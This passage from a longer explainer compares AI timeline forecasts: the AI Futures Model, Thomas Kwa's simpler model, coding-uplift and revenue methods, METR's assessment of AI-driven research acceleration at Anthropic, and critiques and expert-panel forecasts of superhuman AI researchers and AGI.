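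Experiments also need compute, no matter how quickly AI writes the code. A researcher who spends half of a project coding and half waiting for results could at most double their pace if coding were instant. With inputs in the middle of METR's ranges, ten times as much research labour multiplies research output by only about 1.6, while ten times as much compute multiplies it by almost five.

### How the AI Futures Model works

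Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model also included this loop. It divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. It based the compute requirement for AGI on comparisons with the human brain and originally gave a date of 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

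The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 uses METR's time horizons instead of the brain. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute would produce it.

As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding. The extra coding labour has diminishing returns, so the equivalent of 16 times as many programmers makes coding only about four times as fast. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, which leads to better algorithms and raises effective compute again. The company reaches AC when AI working alone, on 5% of the company's compute, can match all its human programmers working without AI.

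After that, faster coding helps less and less because the company doesn't have enough compute for all the experiments it could run. Further gains come mostly from research taste, which lets a company learn more from the same number of experiments. Lifland's median guess was that a top researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times a typical researcher's. The model reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when AI can match the top researchers' taste using 1% of the company's compute and can do all the coding.

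From then on, AI improves itself without human help. In some simulations it goes from SAR to superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until the company gets more compute. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives along the way, but the AI Futures Project warns that the model converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else very roughly. Its dates for TED-AI are therefore less reliable than its dates for AC, even though TED-AI is the milestone that matters most to accountants or lawyers.

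The forecaster gives a range for each input, and a computer runs many simulations with values from those ranges. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons so far | METR's tests |
| Growth in compute and research staff | Recent trends, plus guesses about when they will slow |
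| Time horizon that an AC needs | Judgment (Lifland chose 125 years) |
| Whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier | Judgment |
| How much AI already speeds up coding | Judgment, informed by surveys and experiments |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | Judgment |

### The first results

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AC was late 2029, as he and his colleagues later reported. He intuitively expected AC sooner than the model predicted, but decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

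With Lifland's inputs, the model gave late 2030, but he set his own median about a year and a half later, in mid-2032. He thought the model probably had mistakes he hadn't found, and that a shortage of good training data might slow progress more than it allowed for. He had made the same kind of correction in April 2025, and by December he thought the corrected date looked better than the original.

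For the period after AC, Lifland adjusted the results in the other direction, toward faster progress. The model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of AC and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that speeds up chip design and production.

The April 2025 model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. The AI Futures Project puts the overall delay at three to five years and attributes most of it to better modeling of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The new model gives much smaller speed-ups during this period. Suppose AC is six years of research away at the pace people could manage without AI. It arrives in three years if AI doubles the average pace along the way, but in five if AI raises the pace by only a fifth.

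Kokotajlo's forecast moved less. He told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that it had shifted from roughly 2027 to 2029, and that he was eager for real data on these early speed-ups.

The AI Futures Project also says that changing the model altered its views more than new evidence about AI did. One reader wrote that the size of the shift made them trust the team's forecasting less. The team was right to correct the model, but the size of the correction suggests that its simulations understate the uncertainty. The simulations vary the inputs to one set of equations, so they don't measure how far the date would move if the equations were wrong again.

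### A guess that can move the date by 21 years

Thomas Kwa of METR, who wrote the simpler model, objected that the AI Futures Model has 33 inputs and depends far too much on one of them. This input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. Changing it can move the forecast date for AC from 2028 to 2049.

The AI Futures Project argues that doublings of AI's time horizon must eventually get easier, because it expects AI to reach an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never does. A physicist who reads the project's blog replied that AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A programmer might do ten years of programming in a career, so an AI that could reliably handle a ten-year task would already be beyond any person. The physicist suspected that even a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough to replace programmers.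 One of the model's builders agreed that a steady exponential with a shorter required horizon was a reasonable view, and said users can enter it on the website.

But this leaves users with another important guess. Going from a one-month horizon to Lifland's 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings, if a working year has 2,000 hours. That would take a little over three years if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about six years if they double every seven months.

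Kwa's model has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. It starts from the share of AI research that AI can do. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

Kwa guessed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research work in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. At 99%, the speed-up would be 100 times. As effective compute grows, the share rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

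The median date for 99% automation in Kwa's model is 2032. Kwa made several assumptions that should delay it, including that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially and that some research always needs people. He also left out any separate gain from superhuman research taste. He concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

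Kwa's model only weakly supports a median of around 2032. He spent about 15 hours on it, took many of the inputs from other timeline models or from asking around, and doesn't put much weight on the exact year. He also doubted that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The model does show that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require the AI Futures Project's most disputed assumption.

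### Coding uplift as a replacement for time horizons

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project shared some of these doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They still used time horizons to set the effective compute that AC requires, but added coding uplift and revenue as two other ways to set it.

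Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors track how fast the amount above 1 is doubling:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This puts AC in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

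| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | early 2030 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast date depends little on the uplift assumed at AC, which is a big advantage over forecasting from time horizons. Raising the uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, delays the date by about four months. The doubling time matters far more, and the evidence for it is poor.

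Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for the current uplift is a compromise between differing estimates. A METR experiment found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees estimated 4 on average in an April 2026 survey. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

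The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would be a doubling every two months. The authors lengthened it to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

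They recognise that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but point out that the doubling time is wrong only if the exaggeration has been growing. This is correct if people exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same factor each time. However, the surveys also had different respondents and averaged the answers differently, which could explain some of the apparent growth. The 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later poll.

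### How well can people judge their own uplift?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might, for example, use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project hardly benefits if the dashboard isn't important. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question.

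METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI progress, so surveys that ask about speed could overstate the loop's strength. Even the lower figures may be too high. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about that result. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

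Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents weren't a representative sample. But METR asked them the same question about three years, so their answers can go into the uplift formula. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The amount above 1 doubled in about seven months over the first year, but respondents expected the next doubling to take about 20 months. Starting from March 2026, uplift would reach 20 in August 2028 at the faster rate and in mid-2033 at the slower one. Neither date is a proper forecast of AC, because most of these people don't work at leading AI companies and they were judging all their work rather than just coding. But the five-year gap comes entirely from the difference between the growth they reported for the past year and the growth they expected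 over the next.

Records of what employees produce avoid the problem of self-reports but are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

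### Revenue, and three methods that agree

The revenue method assumes that a leading AI company earns more as its models improve. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses a company's revenue when it reaches AC, and the model converts that revenue into a capability level. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project expected growth to slow and assumed a current rate of five to seven times a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a guess that is ten times too high makes the forecast date for AC about 15 months later.

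Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog trusted this method least. Revenue can rise because more firms try AI or because suppliers finance their own customers, even if the models don't improve. Competition can also keep revenue down while the models get much better. The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on factors other than capability, such as profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and say they tried to allow for this when choosing the inputs. They gave uplift the most weight, about half in Kokotajlo's case.

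With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift version of the full model gave October 2027 for AC, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. The October 2027 date is seven months earlier than the simple formula's, partly because uplift grows faster in the full model as AI takes over the last coding tasks. Kokotajlo reported that the other two methods gave basically the same answer, which made him slightly more confident. His overall median was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

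The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use the same model of how AI speeds up research and each forecaster chose their own inputs for all of them. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. The two-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts better shows how much still depends on judgment, since both had access to the same evidence and equations.

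### When could a company do without its programmers?

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether uplift can predict AC at all, because AI might greatly multiply the output of human programmers and still produce nothing without them. Under the formula in Kwa's model, for example, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work, but if it can't do the other 5%, a company without programmers finishes nothing.

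One of the model's developers replied that AI will take over coding gradually until it can do all of it, so uplift is a fair measure of how close it is. The model assumes this. By default, its curve for the share of coding that AI can do would level off at 105%, so it eventually passes 100% and programmers have nothing left to do. Kwa's curve never reaches 100%, and he called the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The two curves could look nearly the same for years before anyone could tell which was right.

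Even then, it might not be obvious that a company had reached AC. A reader of the spring update by Kokotajlo and colleagues asked how anyone would know, since companies may never have to choose between their programmers and their AI. The reader also wondered whether AI might make development 10 or 100 times faster while one remaining weakness kept the programmers in their jobs. The person who had questioned the uplift method later suggested that managers might instead start giving work directly to AI long before uplift reaches 32, because it's easier than asking an employee.

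## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what does that do to the dates?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had to estimate AI's effect on research mostly from surveys. By November it had better evidence, at least for one company. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff at Anthropic examined whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup came from AI. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

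### Twice the old pace

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the exact figure and wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

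The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

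METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the original speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

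Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question either.

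Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

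The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Before its stock market launch in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

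### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In an essay published the next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

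Her argument starts from the two sources of effective compute, training compute and better algorithms. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, but it doesn't make the company's supply of chips grow faster. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for the whole speed-up:

algorithm speed-up = (overall speed-up − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If growth in compute accounted for half of past AI progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If compute accounted for a third, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

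Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. The required increase in labour is 9-fold if compute supplied half of past progress, and about 6-fold if it supplied a third.

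The result depends heavily on the overall speed-up:

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Labour uplift if compute supplied half of past progress | Labour uplift if compute supplied a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.7 times | 5.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

Even if the formula is right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore compatible with anything from a doubling of research labour to a 25-fold increase.

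Because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses an algorithm speed-up of 2 to 3, which implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises the uplift to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. A company that makes three years of algorithmic progress in one year has used up three years' worth of the easier ideas but has hired only one year's worth of new staff. To keep up that pace, it needs more and more labour from AI, so the uplift must be higher after several months than at the start.

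Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain. It is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported. She also stresses how large a tenfold uplift is. It is as if each researcher could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would achieve less, since ten people get much less than ten times as much done as one.

Ryan Greenblatt had used the same definition in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive...*. He was replying to Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive, and he thought it very unlikely that the figure was correct under that definition. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

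### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

METR's report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, which came out on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Going 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9 gives the same number. They calculated that Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure.

They then forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways:

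| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff members' self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that each extra index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
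| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent fast pace but doesn't speed up further. It gives the later date when it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The method based on index points gives December if the staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate. It gives July if AI did no meaningful automation until a year ago, because the uplift must then have grown more steeply. If AI can keep speeding up its own improvement through software alone, Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, so SAR would have to come before that.

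The full AI Futures Model gives the earliest date because it allows for further speed-ups as AI automates more of the research, and because it assumes present models have more research taste. In its median simulation, AI already had the taste of an average human researcher in September 2026. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because most simulations that reach 1.7 times by November were growing faster than that.

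All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the median forecast for SAR from Kokotajlo, usually the most bullish of them, was the end of 2028.

The dates are close together partly because the methods share evidence. Most of them use Anthropic's measurements or reports from its staff, so a mistake about Anthropic would affect nearly every row. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt the errors would change the main conclusions.

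Their own model gives another reason for caution. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs from August, it gave a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Someone who fully trusted the model should have doubted METR's finding. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. METR's report would then raise a 4% chance that the speed-up was real to only 20%.

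The forecasters decided instead that the model had been wrong, which is reasonable given how many of its inputs are guesses. They looked for the cause but couldn't reach strong conclusions. Yet the February 2027 date comes from the same model, using only what had been its least likely simulations. If the model was wrong about how quickly AI would start to speed up research, it may also be wrong about what happens next.

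### What a doubling does to a 2032 date

Someone can accept METR's estimate without accepting a 2027 date. Consider a forecaster who thought in November 2026 that a milestone was six years away at the old pace, and so due in late 2032:

| Pace compared with the old one | New date |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | early 2031 |
| 2 times | late 2029 |
| 3 times | late 2028 |
| 2 times now, doubling every year | mid-2028 |

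If the pace of progress doubles and stays there, the date moves forward by three years. Even if the pace doubled every year, the milestone wouldn't arrive in 2027. To expect it by the end of that year, a forecaster has to believe it was only about two or three years away at the old pace. The 2027 forecasts therefore depend on how close AI already is to doing research alone, as well as on how fast it is improving.

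Cotra argues that the pace probably won't stay constant. She says that simply extrapolating the loop between faster research and better AI gives superintelligence within a year. She thinks METR's findings point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers' projections, including *AI 2027*.

### Google DeepMind saw no speed-up

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and didn't find it. According to its October report, covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of its production code, but the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

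Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression at the end of November, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

These statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a lot, but only enough to keep progress at its old pace. The gains Kavukcuoglu meant may also have come after the October measurements. But the index is better evidence than a general remark in an interview, and it suggests a leading company can automate most of its coding without a visible jump in its overall progress.

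In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) sees Google DeepMind's recent success as further evidence that AI's help isn't yet decisive. Tadepalli points out that six months earlier, the company's best public model was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If stronger internal models were the main driver of progress, those two companies should have pulled further ahead, but Google DeepMind largely caught up. Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic and OpenAI probably still have better unreleased models. A company with a lot of compute might also keep up for a while even if AI helped its researchers less.

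OpenAI's data also look less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic. Ramez Naam compared benchmarks and the *AI 2027* scenario with work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that, at 80% success, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times as long as those AI could handle on OpenAI's internal work and 114 times as long as on Google's. So AI research may be speeding up ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule while AI's ability to work alone is far behind it.

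Naam considers whether Anthropic is simply far ahead of the others, but he couldn't test this properly because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. He calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Anthropic may have sped up because it finally got the full benefit of training models to reason with reinforcement learning. The whole field sped up in a similar way in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster that April, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

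In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, when their rate of progress roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, by about the same amount, and nobody had credited AI coding agents with the first speed-up because the agents weren't good enough at the time.

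This could also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. The comparison period begins in March 2024, so for OpenAI it already contains most of the faster growth.

METR agrees that other factors probably helped start the acceleration in 2025, but thinks AI now accounts for most of it. A one-off improvement in training could explain why progress sped up, but METR thinks progress could not have stayed that fast a year later without AI's help. This is a good reply if METR has evidence for it, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

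Another possibility is a single large jump. Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, and the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested it might be a larger kind of model with more compute behind it. If so, later models could return to a slower pace.

Mowshowitz replies that only people looking at public models could have accepted this explanation. Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving quickly after Mythos Preview, and adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

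A combination of the two explanations still fits. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used AI to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before matched the scores quite well. So did a version with the faster growth starting ten weeks later, at 1.69 times the old rate. dprkay's best guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently become twice as fast. That would mean a smaller speed-up for the year, but the trend would be worrying because the pace would still be rising.

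Hiring may have contributed as well. dprkay noticed that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third favoured a different explanation that doesn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

### More compute for experiments

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. He later became less convinced, mainly because METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute Anthropic's researchers use for experiments.

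Under Cotra's equal weighting, each doubling of experiment compute above its old trend halves the labour uplift needed to explain the same progress. If experiment compute is twice the trend, the required uplift falls from 9 to 4.5, or from about 6 to about 3.

Tadepalli used a similar formula from Greenblatt, in which progress on algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling experiment compute then makes algorithms improve 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, overall progress becomes 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

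Tadepalli has no figure for how quickly Anthropic's experiment compute grew. He argues from incentives, since a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. His second post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), estimates that allowing for this growth in compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

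For forecasting, it matters a lot whether the speed-up came from AI's help with research or from extra compute, even if AI arguably deserves some credit for the compute because Anthropic would otherwise have had less use for it. Anthropic can copy a better AI researcher as soon as it has one, so AI's help with research can build on itself within months. Extra chips have to come from other uses or from manufacturers whose output grows much more slowly. If experiment compute explains half of the speed-up, the feedback loop is weaker than Cotra's calculation implies, and the pace is less likely to keep doubling.

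### Are researchers really working ten times faster?

The reported 12-fold uplift comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the company's eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

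Tadepalli tested the high uplift figures by asking what Anthropic should be willing to give up to keep its best AI models. Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers work seven times as fast, algorithms improve 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). Losing that speedup would slow progress as much as cutting experiment compute to about 9% of its current level. So if the uplift were really sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or dismissing 98% of its researchers, to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

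In an OpenAI survey of its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Tadepalli calculates that these answers correspond to a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

This probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding agent and the question excludes its contribution. It is still a fair comparison with Anthropic's recent acceleration, most of which came after GPT-5.2 appeared. However, the respondents work at a different company, and they may be no better at valuing compute than at judging their own speed. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

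Cotra works backward from METR's estimate of overall progress. Her result happens to agree with the polls but doesn't rely on them. But if the true uplift is closer to 2 than to 10, AI can't have caused most of a doubling in progress, and METR's 80% must be too high.

### From AI research to all white-collar work

Even if the 2027 forecast for SAR is right, TED-AI may take much longer. Tadepalli points out that METR studied progress in AI research and has no evidence about how quickly an automated researcher could produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field. Many people with long timelines expect a delay at this stage because developers would need data from fields where it is hard to collect.

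The AI Futures Project's forecast leaves little room for such a delay. If SAR has an 80% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI has a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, then TED-AI follows by the end of the year in about four out of five cases where SAR arrives in 2027. If TED-AI's chance is 35%, the bottom of the forecasters' range, it follows in a little under half of those cases.

They expect a quick transition because a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could work on whatever holds AI back in other fields, including its need for large amounts of data. But it couldn't speed up a court case or a company's annual audit, and if AI has to learn from how such work turns out, the transition could take years.

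## Why do expert panels and some researchers expect it later?

The people who forecast a superhuman researcher in 2027 are a small group who have worked on the question for years. Larger panels give much later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists for forecasts, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments). The panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers from 20 April to 11 May.

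### The question behind 2050

The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated the date, assuming this happens, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of a date before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

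So 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives this century. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional curve has to reach a higher point:

50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%

That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so the overall median is about 2057. In the same way, the overall chance reaches 25% in about 2042 instead of 2039. These dates are approximate because the calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.

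The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take people eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before it closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the old pace of one every seven months, so the experts' 2030 date requires a sharp slowdown.

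But a faster trend might not change their AGI date much, because they expect AGI to arrive 20 years after AI can reliably do eight-hour tasks. If horizons kept doubling every seven months for those 20 years, AI could do tasks that would take a person tens of millions of years. The experts must expect the trend to break, or think AGI depends mostly on abilities that METR's tasks don't measure.

The experts do expect AI to have large effects before then. On a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society, they gave an average 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity by 2040, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, though the experts give AGI only about a 22% chance by then. Someone who counts an impact like electricity's as transformative could therefore use the same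 panel's answers to support a median before 2040.

### Other panels, other dates

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Their median for the first "general AI" moved from 2033 in February to November 2030 in the second half of 2026, when they gave a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Their median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027.

On Metaculus, the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding this to the September 2027 forecast for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI. However, adding two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the total, and fewer people answered the superintelligence question. The site's definition of general AI also requires robotic skills, which a superintelligence might not have at first.

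Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records, forecast when AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. Judges try hard to expose the AI, which competes with a person who knows more than 95% of the population and can consult experts. Eight members gave median dates ranging from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety averaged these to get 2041. The median of the eight dates is 2038, and Epoch AI got 2043 by fitting a curve to each forecast and combining the odds, so the choice of method can move the date by five years.

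| Panel | Answers from | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2041 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the Institute defines it | 2050 if it comes before 2100, about 2057 overall |
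| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the Institute defines it | 2047 if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | First "general AI" | November 2030 |

### How much do definitions and wording explain?

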